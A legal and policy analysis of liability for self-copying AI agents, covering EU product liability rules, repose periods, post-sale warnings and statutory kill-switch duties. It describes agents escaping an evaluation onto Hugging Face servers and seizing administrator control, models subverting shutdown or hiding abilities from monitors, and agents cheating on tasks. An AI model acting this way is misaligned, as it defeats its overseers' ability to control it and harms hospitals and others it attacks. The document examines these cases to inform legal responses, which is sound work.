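A developer would answer that the law requires a discoverable defect in its own model, and that a general worry about models is not enough. In those experiments, researchers told the agents to spread, and the UK's AI Security Institute had not seen agents try this spontaneously by the end of 2025. The developer may have run the same tests in January and found nothing.

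Courts have faced a similar argument over infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. An English court rejected the defense because doctors knew at the time that some donated blood carried the virus, even though they could not tell which bags did. A Dutch court had accepted the defense in 1999 for blood infected with HIV, because the screening test could not have detected the virus in that donation.

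The English approach is the better guide for AI because the defense would otherwise be strongest for the products that are hardest to test, and developers would have less reason to improve their tests. Under the English approach, the defense should fail for a model that hacks well and runs as an agent. The answer is less clear for spontaneous copying, but experiments by Greenblatt and others, and by Zhang and others, had already produced attempts that nobody requested. The defense is most plausible for small models. A developer could argue that its model could not complete the steps in January and managed them in December only because other people had written better harnesses. Even then, the patient could cite Anthropic's forecast that small models would catch up by the end of 2026.

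Member states can remove the defense in some circumstances. A country that already excludes it may continue to do so if it notifies the European Commission by December 9, 2026, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will. Germany keeps the defense, except for genetically engineered products. A country can also newly exclude the defense for a specific category of products if this is proportionate and serves a public interest such as security, but it must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government worried about escaped copies could use this power to remove the defense for, say, models above a certain hacking ability, without a change to EU law.

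### Open-weight models

The user in case B downloaded a free model and told it to spread. The directive exempts software that is free and open-source and that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that releases an open-weight model may fail both conditions.

First, the software must be free and open-source. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Many developers publish weights but not the training code or data, and some licenses prohibit certain uses. A court would have to decide whether weights alone are equivalent to source code. A developer that argued they were might then have trouble denying that its model was a product, or might try to make both arguments by saying that source code is not a product either.

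To be exempt, the developer must also have acted outside a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, because the directive covers products that businesses supply free of charge, and its recitals give sponsorship campaigns as an example. Uploading software to an open repository counts as commercial supply only if the upload is part of a business. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, also sells cloud computing and access to AI models, so a claimant could argue that its free releases attract customers. Januschewsky, a small-business owner, tentatively reaches a similar view about free tools on a company's website. A university that published the same weights for research would usually be exempt. If a company then built those weights into a commercial product, that company would be liable for their defects.

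A claimant who gets past the exemption still has to show a defect. The worm did what its user told it to do, and courts do not usually call a tool defective because someone used it to commit a crime. The directive takes account of misuse only if it is foreseeable and "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and deliberately releasing a worm is hardly reasonable. The claimant could answer that the public is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to refuse such an instruction. If a court agreed, the user's crime would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive forbids reducing it on account of a third party's act. A court seems more likely to accept this argument if the model complied with a plain request than if the user had first removed its safeguards.

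If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, but a file downloaded from abroad may have no importer. A distributor can be liable if it does not name a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. It is uncertain whether a website that hosts model weights is a distributor, particularly because EU law gives hosting services some separate protection.

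### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work at all. The hospital that was attacked therefore could not claim for its own losses under these rules.

| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
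|---|---|
| The patient's medical costs and lost earnings | Yes |
| The patient's pain | Yes, if national law compensates pain |
| Family photographs wiped from a nurse's own laptop | Yes, unless the nurse can restore them at no cost |
| A self-employed doctor's deleted case files | No, because the doctor used them for work |
| The hospital's $3 million in restoration costs | No, because the hospital is not a natural person and the data were professional |
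| The pharmacy's two weeks of lost business | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Patients' records published online | No, but data protection law may give them a claim |

A company whose servers an agent has invaded is in the same position as the hospital. Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its machines, even if OpenAI's models had been on sale in the EU and plainly defective. The client in case C gets nothing for its cloud bill or its overwritten accounts, although it has the best evidence of a defect in the four cases. A business can recover money under the directive only by taking over an injured person's claim, as an insurer may after paying for the patient's treatment.

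The directive gives strong protection to the people it covers. Developers cannot limit their liability through terms of use, and national law cannot cap it. Januschewsky notes that the directive also removes the old €500 deductible for property damage.

Excluding businesses weakens deterrence. In the running example, four-fifths of the $1 billion harm is purely financial, which the directive doesn't cover. If businesses suffer three-quarters of the remaining $200 million, the developer would owe $50 million under the directive. Better containment would then save the developer an average of 0.008 × $50 million = $400,000 a year, while saving society $8 million. The drafters wrote the directive to protect consumers and excluded businesses to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, but self-copying agents are likely to do much of their damage to companies' computers.

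### National fault law and the withdrawn directive

Businesses have to rely instead on national law, which the directive leaves intact for claims based on something other than a defect, such as fault or breach of contract. For an attack inside the EU, courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so the same escape can have different legal consequences in different countries.

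German law compensates people and companies for careless damage to listed interests, including health and property, but generally not for purely financial loss. Some German courts have treated the deletion of stored data as damage to the disk that held it, which would help the hospital, but the pharmacy would probably lose. French law has no such list. Anyone whose fault causes a loss, even a purely financial one, must compensate it if the loss is certain and follows directly from the fault, so a French pharmacy would have a real chance.

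France also makes people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their custody. In the *Franck* case (1941), a thief killed someone with a stolen car, and the country's highest civil court held that the owner was not liable under this rule because he had lost the use, direction and control of the car. A developer whose model had escaped would make the same argument, and the claimant would probably have to prove carelessness.

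The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The hospital could have used these rules, which were not limited to natural persons, but they would have helped it less than the product rules help the patient. A general-purpose model that can hack is not necessarily a high-risk system under EU law, and the presumption covered only causation, so the hospital would normally still have had to prove that the developer was at fault.

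## Duties and deadlines when copies persist for years

A copy that escapes in 2028 may still be running in 2039, long after its developer has stopped selling the model. Some legal rules require a manufacturer to monitor a product after release, and to warn people or recall it if it proves dangerous. Others set deadlines for suing, and a victim who misses the deadline gets nothing from the developer, even if the developer was plainly at fault.

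### Warnings after release

Section 10 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability (1998) makes sellers liable for harm that results from their failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so when:

- it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume they are unaware of the risk;
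- a warning can reach those people and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a man was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car. The only warning against riding there was a decal on the dashboard. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. There was also evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the car, so it could easily have found someone to warn. The federal court predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would adopt section 10, and it allowed the claimants to present their evidence.

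A developer whose model has escaped can identify the large cloud companies that might be hosting the copy and the makers of any software the copy is known to exploit, even though it cannot know which hospital the copy will attack. These companies could act on a warning, so a court could find a duty to warn them without requiring the developer to contact everyone who owns a computer. The burden would be small compared with the harm prevented. If notifying them cost $200,000 and lowered the chance of a $1 billion harm by only 0.1 percentage points, it would reduce expected harm by $1 million.

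Manufacturers dislike the duty to warn after a sale because it has no fixed end. According to *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003), the law professors who drafted the Restatement volume called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". The lack of an end date is the duty's main advantage for victims of a copy that runs for a decade.

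Section 10 covers only sellers and distributors, so it does not fit case A, in which the model escaped before release. Section 39 of another volume of the Third Restatement may apply instead. It requires anyone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm to take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the earlier conduct was not careless. Under this rule, even a developer that contained its test as well as possible would have to act once it learned that the model had escaped.

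### What a recall could mean

US courts are much less willing to require recalls. Under section 11 of the same product liability volume, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Bexis (2024), who blogs for lawyers defending manufacturers, collects dozens of decisions refusing to go further. The judges mainly reasoned that manufacturers would hesitate to improve their products if each improvement obliged them to recall the older ones, and that agencies can weigh the costs of a recall better than juries can. California law is less settled than Bexis's list suggests, because the state's standard jury instructions include one on negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product.

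The first reason hardly applies to an escaped copy, which is dangerous because it is loose, not because a better model has come out. The second is stronger, since recalling software that nobody can find would need help from many companies and probably several governments. Section 11 also gives a cautious developer a reason not to start a recall, since it could be liable for carrying one out badly.

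The closest precedent for recalling software at a distance involved a phone. Brenner (2025), in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, a German study of manufacturers' monitoring duties, describes how Samsung dealt with owners who kept their Galaxy Note 7 despite the fire risk. It sent out an update that stopped the battery from charging. That worked because the phones still accepted Samsung's updates, whereas an escaped copy has no reason to accept anything from its developer. The developer would have to use less direct methods:

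- *Revoking keys.* The developer can cancel any passwords, accounts and payment details the copy took with it. This may leave the copy unable to pay for its server, unless it has found other money. OpenAI revoked credentials in early July 2026, and its agents reached the internet again within days through a different flaw.
- *Warning hosts.* A cloud company that knows what to look for can check suspicious customers and switch off their machines. It has no access to a computer in someone's home.
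- *Publishing identifiers.* The developer can publish the hash of the weights, along with network addresses the copy has used. The hash stops working once anyone retrains the model.
- *Patching the weakness.* The developer can tell software makers which flaw the copy exploits. A patch protects against every version of the copy, including retrained ones, but only against that flaw.

The last step depends on companies that had nothing to do with the escape. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, will require manufacturers to fix exploitable weaknesses without delay. Brenner argues that warning users will not be enough to satisfy this duty, and that users harmed by a missing fix should be able to sue in Germany. If so, the hospital attacked in case A might have a claim against the maker of the software it used.

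Nobody in this list deletes the copy, because a developer that broke into a stranger's computer to remove it would itself risk committing the offense of unauthorized access. Governments have lawfully removed software this way. In 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software, without first asking the owners. A developer that can tell the police where copies are running may therefore achieve more than one that acts alone, although a US warrant does not reach a server in Finland.

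### Monitoring duties in Europe

Section 10 considers what the seller should have known, but it does not specify how hard the seller must look. German law is more demanding. According to Legal 500's *Germany Product Liability*, fault-based liability there covers failures in product monitoring as well as in design, manufacture and instructions. Manufacturers must follow up complaints and look for signs of danger themselves.

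Under German law, what a developer must do about a danger depends on what will avert it. In a 2008 case about hazardous adjustable beds for people needing care, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer did not have to pay for refitting them, because a warning was enough. Brenner argues that for software, the duty will usually require a security update. He finds no rigid time limit on monitoring, though a duty to recall may weaken into a duty to warn as a product ages. Eleven years after an AI system escaped, a German court could still expect its developer to pass on what it knew.

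Article 72 of the EU's AI Act (2024) separately requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform "throughout their lifetime". The Act's amended Chapter IX gives the European Commission until September 2, 2027, to issue guidance on how to plan this monitoring.

The duty would do little about escaped copies. It covers only high-risk systems, which excludes many general-purpose models. Much of the data would come from deployers, and an escaped copy has no deployer. The EU has also postponed the obligations for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems on the market before then generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

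Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2025* (2025) notes that a manufacturer with reason to believe it has put a dangerous consumer product on the EU market also has a duty to correct the problem and inform consumers, if necessary by withdrawing or recalling the product. A developer could quickly withdraw its chatbot from sale, but a copy that had already escaped would keep running.

### Two kinds of deadline

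A *limitation period* usually starts when the victim discovers the harm or should have discovered it. A *repose period* starts when the product is sold or released, so it can end before anyone has been hurt.

The European Union's product liability directive sets two deadlines. A victim must sue within three years of the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a business liable for it. Her right to compensation also ends ten years after the product went on the market or into service, unless she has started proceedings by then. The ten years become 25 if she could not sue in time because her injury was slow to appear.

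Suppose a model goes on sale in the EU in March 2027, a copy injures a patient in May 2036, and investigators need until January 2038 to work out whose copy it was. Under the limitation period, she could sue until January 2041, but the repose period would have ended in March 2037, ten months before she learned whom to sue.

US states set their own deadlines. Georgia generally allows product claims for ten years after the first sale, North Carolina for twelve years after the first purchase and Texas for fifteen years after the defendant's sale. California and New York have no general repose period for products. Georgia's statute preserves the manufacturer's duty to warn of dangers it knows about, so a failure-to-warn claim may survive after a design claim has expired.

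Under these statutes, the period starts with a sale. A developer that gives its weights away, or sells access to a model it keeps on its own servers, may find it hard to show that the period ever began. The same difficulty arises if the model escaped before anyone could buy it.

California's limitation period for personal injury is two years. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), another case about the drug DES, the state's Supreme Court held that the period starts once a victim suspects that someone's wrongdoing injured her, even if she does not know whose. She can sue unnamed defendants and identify them later, but she normally has only three years from filing to serve them with papers. California's rule is harder on victims of untraceable copies than the EU's, under which a three-year limitation period does not start until the victim can identify a defendant.

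The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would give victims six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. This period would run even while investigators were still tracing the copy. The bill has no repose period for closed models, but for open-weight models it covers only harm that occurs within five years of release.

### Case D from 2027 to 2039

In case D as first described, the model escaped before release, so a period that runs from release would never start, and the EU directive would probably not apply. Suppose instead that the developer starts selling the model in March 2027 and that a copy escapes in June 2028. Strangers find the copy and retrain it in 2031. In May 2039 the copy wipes a hospital's records, and a patient suffers an immediate allergic reaction.

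| Rule | Deadline that matters | Is a claim against the developer still in time? |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, ten years | March 2037 | No |
| EU directive, 25 years for slow injuries | March 2052 | No, because her injury appeared at once |
| German fault-based liability | End of 2042 if she learns the facts in 2039, and at most 30 years after the breach | Yes |
| Georgia, product claim | March 2037 | No, except perhaps for failure to warn |
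| Texas, product claim | Two years from injury, within fifteen years of sale | Yes, until May 2041 |
| California, negligence | Two years from injury | Yes, until May 2041 |
| ARCH Act, closed model | Six years from discovery | Yes, until May 2045, if the harm was catastrophic |
| ARCH Act, same model released as open weights | Harm must occur by March 2032 | No |

The Georgia and Texas rows assume that selling access counts as selling a product. A patient who meets the deadline must still prove the case, which in California means proving negligence.

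The EU results are the oddest because the directive does not require proof of carelessness and helps victims with evidence, yet the patient's claim under it expires first, leaving only national fault law. The 25-year exception does not help because it applies only to injuries that are slow to appear, such as an illness in 2045 caused by harmful dust inhaled in 2030. The patient was injured within minutes, although the danger that caused the injury had existed for eleven years.

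### Whether copying or retraining restarts the clock

A victim might argue that each copy is a new product with its own ten-year period. The EU usually dates each item separately, which gives this argument some support. If the developer supplied a new download of open weights in 2030, the period for that download might last until 2040.

The argument fails for a copy that the system made of itself. Nobody supplied the copy in the course of business, so it never went on the market. If the copy is a separate product, the developer can say that it did not release that product. If it is the same product as the original, the ten-year period began in 2027. The claimant loses either way, but she is probably better off arguing that the copy and the original are the same product.

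Retraining gives claimants a better chance of a later deadline. Under the European Union's directive, a new ten-year period starts when a substantially modified product goes back on the market or into service. Ordinary updates do not start a new period, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text. If the strangers in case D substantially modified the model and sold it in 2031, claims over the altered version could be brought until 2041, in time for the patient.

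Those claims would mainly be against the strangers. The directive does not specify whether the new period also revives claims against the original developer. The patient could argue that the weights the strangers started from are a component of the altered product, that the developer made that component, and that the new period covers everyone liable for the product. The developer would answer that a new product has a new manufacturer, and that its own responsibility ended in 2037. The developer's argument seems more likely to succeed, because otherwise strangers could extend a company's liability indefinitely by altering its products every few years. If the strangers shared the model for free as a hobby, the new period would not start.

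A developer could remain liable longer for a model it still controls than for an escaped copy that retrains itself. Under the recitals, a substantial modification that results from an AI system's continuous learning counts as a new release when it happens. If the developer still controls the model, each such change gives victims another ten years to sue. The ten-year period may restart just as often for an escaped copy, but the new version has no manufacturer to sue.

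### The argument over repose

People usually defend repose periods by arguing that products age and safety standards rise, so a manufacturer should not be liable indefinitely for something it made under older standards. The EU directive's recitals give this reason for its ten-year period. Evidence also disappears. Even under the six-year record-keeping rule in the Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the developer of a model released in 2027 could delete its test results in 2033, and by 2039 the engineers who ran the tests might remember little.

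The loss of evidence matters most in negligence cases, where a jury has to reconstruct what a careful company would have done years earlier, and less under strict liability. Model weights also keep better than most physical evidence. A machine part corrodes, but an unaltered copy seized years later is identical to the file that escaped, so an expert can still test what it does.

Insurers raise a different objection, that a company selling a policy in 2027 to cover any harm the model ever caused would have to hold money in reserve for decades against a risk it could not price. Tran links the time limits in nuclear liability treaties partly to the limited capacity of private insurers. Insurers can reduce the problem by covering only claims made during the policy year, whenever the underlying mistake occurred, and resetting the price annually. But insurers might then refuse to renew a developer's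 policy after its model escapes.

A repose period is based on the assumption that the danger fades as the product wears out, but software does not wear out. For example, Conficker, a worm that did not involve AI, began to spread in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later.

A ten-year cutoff weakens deterrence more if escaped copies die out slowly. Suppose the yearly harm they cause is proportional to the number still running. If that number halves every two years, only about 3% of the total expected harm comes after the first ten years (five halvings), and the cutoff hardly matters. If it halves every ten years, half the harm comes later, and the developer pays for none of that under the directive. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for AI models. Better defenses may make a 2027 model harmless by 2039, but third parties who retrain it or give it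 a better harness could keep it dangerous.

### Longer periods and later starting points

One solution is a longer period for bringing claims. Tran notes that the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, which many European countries have joined, generally limits claims for property damage to ten years but, since its 2004 revision, allows thirty for personal injury. The EU could extend its 25-year period to products that keep operating after their manufacturer has lost control of them. The patient in case D would then have until 2052. This rule would be simple to apply, but a developer that spent years searching for its lost model would remain liable for as long as one that ignored the escape.

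A deadline for claims that runs from the developer's last failure to act would treat developers that respond promptly differently from those that delay. Suppose the law gave victims ten years from that date. A developer that learned of the escape in June 2028 and took every reasonable step by July 2028 would be free of claims after July 2038. One that told nobody until July 2035 could be sued until July 2045, so a victim who sued between those two deadlines could bring a claim against the second developer but not the first.

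She would still have to show that an earlier warning would have prevented her injury. The second developer would say that any hash it published in 2028 would have become useless when the strangers retrained the model in 2031. Her best answer is that a cloud company could have used the hash to find and delete the copy during those three years, before the strangers got hold of it.

This kind of clock also needs a reasonably clear duty, or neither side will know when the last failure occurred. The duty would have to cover escapes the developer should have discovered as well as those it knew about, because otherwise a company could shorten its exposure by not looking. Congress took a narrower approach for small aircraft in 1994. It gave manufacturers an 18-year repose period, but withdrew the protection from a manufacturer that had knowingly concealed from the aviation regulator required safety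 information relevant to the accident.

The longer period is better for compensating victims, because the patient's injury is the same whether or not the developer searched for its model. Deterrence favors the later starting point, which gives a developer an incentive to act after an escape, whereas under a fixed period it can simply wait for the deadline to pass. A legislature could combine them by allowing thirty years for personal injury claims against any developer whose model escaped, and shortening the period for a developer that had promptly warned hosts and published identifiers. The reduction would have to be modest so that victims do not lose compensation because the developer acted responsibly.

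## Statutory duties to be able to shut a model down

Legislatures can also act before a model hurts anyone by imposing a *shutdown duty*, a requirement to keep the technical ability to stop the model. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A bill now in Congress would create a national one. When the bill appeared in July 2026, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guaranteed that the leading developers could shut their models down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

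| | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, costing over $100 million | Developers above the same number of calculations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100 million of computing, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
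| What they must be able to stop | Training, the model, and derivatives they control | Nothing | The system's output, all user access, particular accounts, and the whole system |
| From when | Before training starts | – | When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes a rule, due within 90 days of enactment |
| Who decides to stop it | The developer, under conditions it sets in advance | – | The developer, or DHS after a serious incident |
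| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation of its other duties | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

### What California considered and what it enacted

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, defined a "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation" of the model's training, of "a covered model controlled by a developer", and of all derivatives under the developer's control. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, but the definition excluded any copy the developer no longer controlled.

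SB 1047 also required the developer to write down in advance when it would carry out a full shutdown, and to follow what it wrote. A written threshold like this might have led OpenAI to stop its hacking test after the alarm on June 27, 2026.

For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the state attorney general could have sought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train such a model. Operators would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

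Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he wanted regulation to rest on more evidence about where AI was heading. Its successor, SB 53, relies mainly on transparency. In July 2025, a state Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, contrasted this with SB 1047, calling it "a disclosure requirement only".

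California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the law's main list of duties, names ten subjects that a large developer must cover in a published safety framework. Shutdown is not among them. The closest are responding to critical safety incidents and managing the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. A developer could address both without promising that it can shut the model down.

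SB 53 could still have some effect on shutdown, because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company states in its framework that it can halt any of its models within an hour, and that is false, the attorney general could seek a fine. But this also gives companies a reason to leave the promise out.

### Which companies the federal bill covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company must meet three conditions before any duty applies:

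- it operates an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices;
- it makes the system available to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A laboratory that had spent $2 billion training a model but had not yet sold anything would meet only the first of the three conditions, so it would not need an off switch, however dangerous the model was. If it launched a product in February 2028 and earned $10 billion from it that year, the duty would begin only in 2029. SB 1047 had no revenue test and would have covered the laboratory before training began.

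Revenue is a reasonable way to spare small companies, but it reflects how many customers a model has, and a model can escape before it has any. DHS could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. In each update, it must consider the burden on small businesses, the model's abilities, and how the company makes the weights available. A future administration could use the same power to narrow the definitions.

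The bill is less clear about an unreleased model at a company that already sells others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The text can also support a broader reading, because it defines a covered system by computing cost alone and requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". On that reading, the developer in case A would need an off switch for the model it was still testing if an earlier model had earned enough to bring the company under the law.

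The computing test may also stop covering some models over time. SB 1047 used cloud prices at the start of training, whereas the federal bill uses the "prevailing" price without fixing a date. If prices halve after a company trains a model for $120 million, the same computation would cost $60 million. The company could then argue that the test no longer covers its model, even though the model is as capable as before.

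### What the switch would have to do

DHS would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop the system's inference (the computation that produces its output), end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In case C, a targeted suspension would let the developer cut off the bookkeeping company's runaway instances without affecting other customers.

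The bill does not define "shut down", and unlike SB 1047, it does not mention training. Leaving out training could matter because developers often train agents by letting them act on real software. A company might argue that a training run has no users and is not the kind of inference the rule was meant to cover. DHS could settle this question in its rule.

The kill switch bill introduced by Reps. Lieu and Moran would make DHS consider requiring developers to be able to slow a system down as well as stop it. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) goes further than the bill's text and describes this ability as mandatory. The graduated measures include reducing the system's speed or computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could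 disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital that relied on a model to read scans could be better off switching to last year's version than losing the model entirely.

A shutdown switch may fail if the model can interfere with it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create an agency to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Removing that ability would be more useful than a switch if it worked, but verifying that a model has lost an ability is much harder than testing a switch, which a regulator can do by pressing it.

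### Emergency orders, appeals and fines

DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a *covered incident* had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
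- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights". This is the closest the bill comes to mentioning self-copying, and it would allow DHS to act before the system sent a copy of itself elsewhere. Case C involves no access to weights, but starting dozens of unrequested instances might fall under the bill's general wording on unintended goals.

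Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users where practicable. DHS would then verify compliance. The preserved weights might later help a victim of an attack on a hospital show whose copy carried it out.

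A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that waited the full 48 hours could spend a week with its product switched off before DHS replied. Ignoring the order for that week could cost it up to $140 million. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

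The daily fines would burden smaller companies far more than larger ones. A company that just met the threshold of $500 million in revenue would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, less than the $2 million daily fine for lacking a switch. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the $20 million daily fine for defying an order and still keep about 85% of its revenue. However, the US attorney general could ask a court to force it to comply.

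A clause on minor violations may weaken the duty more than the size of the fines does. Under the clause, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period makes sense for a fault found in a routine drill, but read literally, the clause would also protect a company that discovered during an emergency that its switch was broken and repaired it four weeks later. Congress could limit the grace period to defects that a company finds before an incident.

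### The exclusion for testing

An incident of any of the four kinds counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion's aim is sensible, because researchers often stage situations in which a model might resist shutdown, and DHS does not need emergency powers over a staged failure.

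The July 2026 breach began in such a test. OpenAI said that it "occurred during an internal evaluation", so the company could argue, as Broadband Breakfast points out, that no covered incident took place, even though its agents ended up on Hugging Face's servers. DHS could answer that the evaluation stopped being structured testing once the agents left it, and that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The bill's definition of red-teaming helps DHS because it requires "a controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a court might hesitate to approve heavy fines based on an ambiguous phrase.

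DHS's reading is better because the exclusion would otherwise protect the companies running the most dangerous tests. Congress could resolve this by excluding only conduct that stays within the test environment. Under either reading, the attack on the hospital in case A should count, because a copy running on a rented server after the test has ended is no longer part of the test.

Even with clearer wording, the bill might have changed little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests. The bill would require a company to be able to shut a model down, but would require it to do so only if DHS ordered it. DHS could hardly have given that order in time, since even OpenAI did not recognize the breach as its own until Hugging Face had contained it.

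The second event the sponsors cite fits the bill's text no better than the first. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A flaw that researchers find before anyone suffers harm is not obviously one of the four kinds of incident. Lieu's office therefore went beyond the bill's text when it said that the bill addresses the problems behind both events.

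### Who decides, and what goes dark

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switches, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified.

The Lieu–Moran bill would let the Trump administration decide when to use the kill switch, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. That choice is contentious. No judge would have to approve an order beforehand. Other governments also have reason to worry, since their hospitals and banks may depend on American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

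Lieu's main reply is that the government has already used such a power without proper rules. The June order barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, but the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework governs when the government should use this power. Lieu says his bill would supply "clear authority and process".

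His reply is persuasive on process. An order under the bill would require a specified kind of incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and the company could go to court. But the bill would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so an administration could still use those instead of the new procedure.

The answer to when a shutdown is justified is weaker. AI agents pursue unintended goals fairly often, for instance when they cheat on a programming task. Nearly any such episode at a covered company could count as loss of control, so the proportionality requirement would be the main limit on DHS. Congress could narrow the definition of loss of control by requiring a serious risk of harm outside the company.

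The power to suspend individual accounts allows a narrow response only if the company can tell which accounts to suspend, which Anthropic could not do in June. The bill does not require companies to verify their users' identities, so an order meant for a few people might again cut off everyone.

Other critics doubt that a switch is needed. Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He would require monitoring instead. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) traces the bill to science fiction, such as an AI system that changes its servers' passwords and locks out its operators. That scenario is less remote than it sounds, since OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's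 shared services in early July. Gates is right that monitoring was the larger failure in that incident. But a company that notices a problem still needs a way to stop it, and if every leading developer already has one, the duty should be only a small burden.

Moran presents the bill as compatible with progress in AI, and one of its supporters compares it to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Customers may trust a system more if someone can stop it, but they may also hesitate to build a business on a model that a government official can turn off within hours.

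### Prospects after the November elections

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived on January 3, 2027. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control both chambers and have elected him chair of their House caucus, the party's fourth-highest House post.

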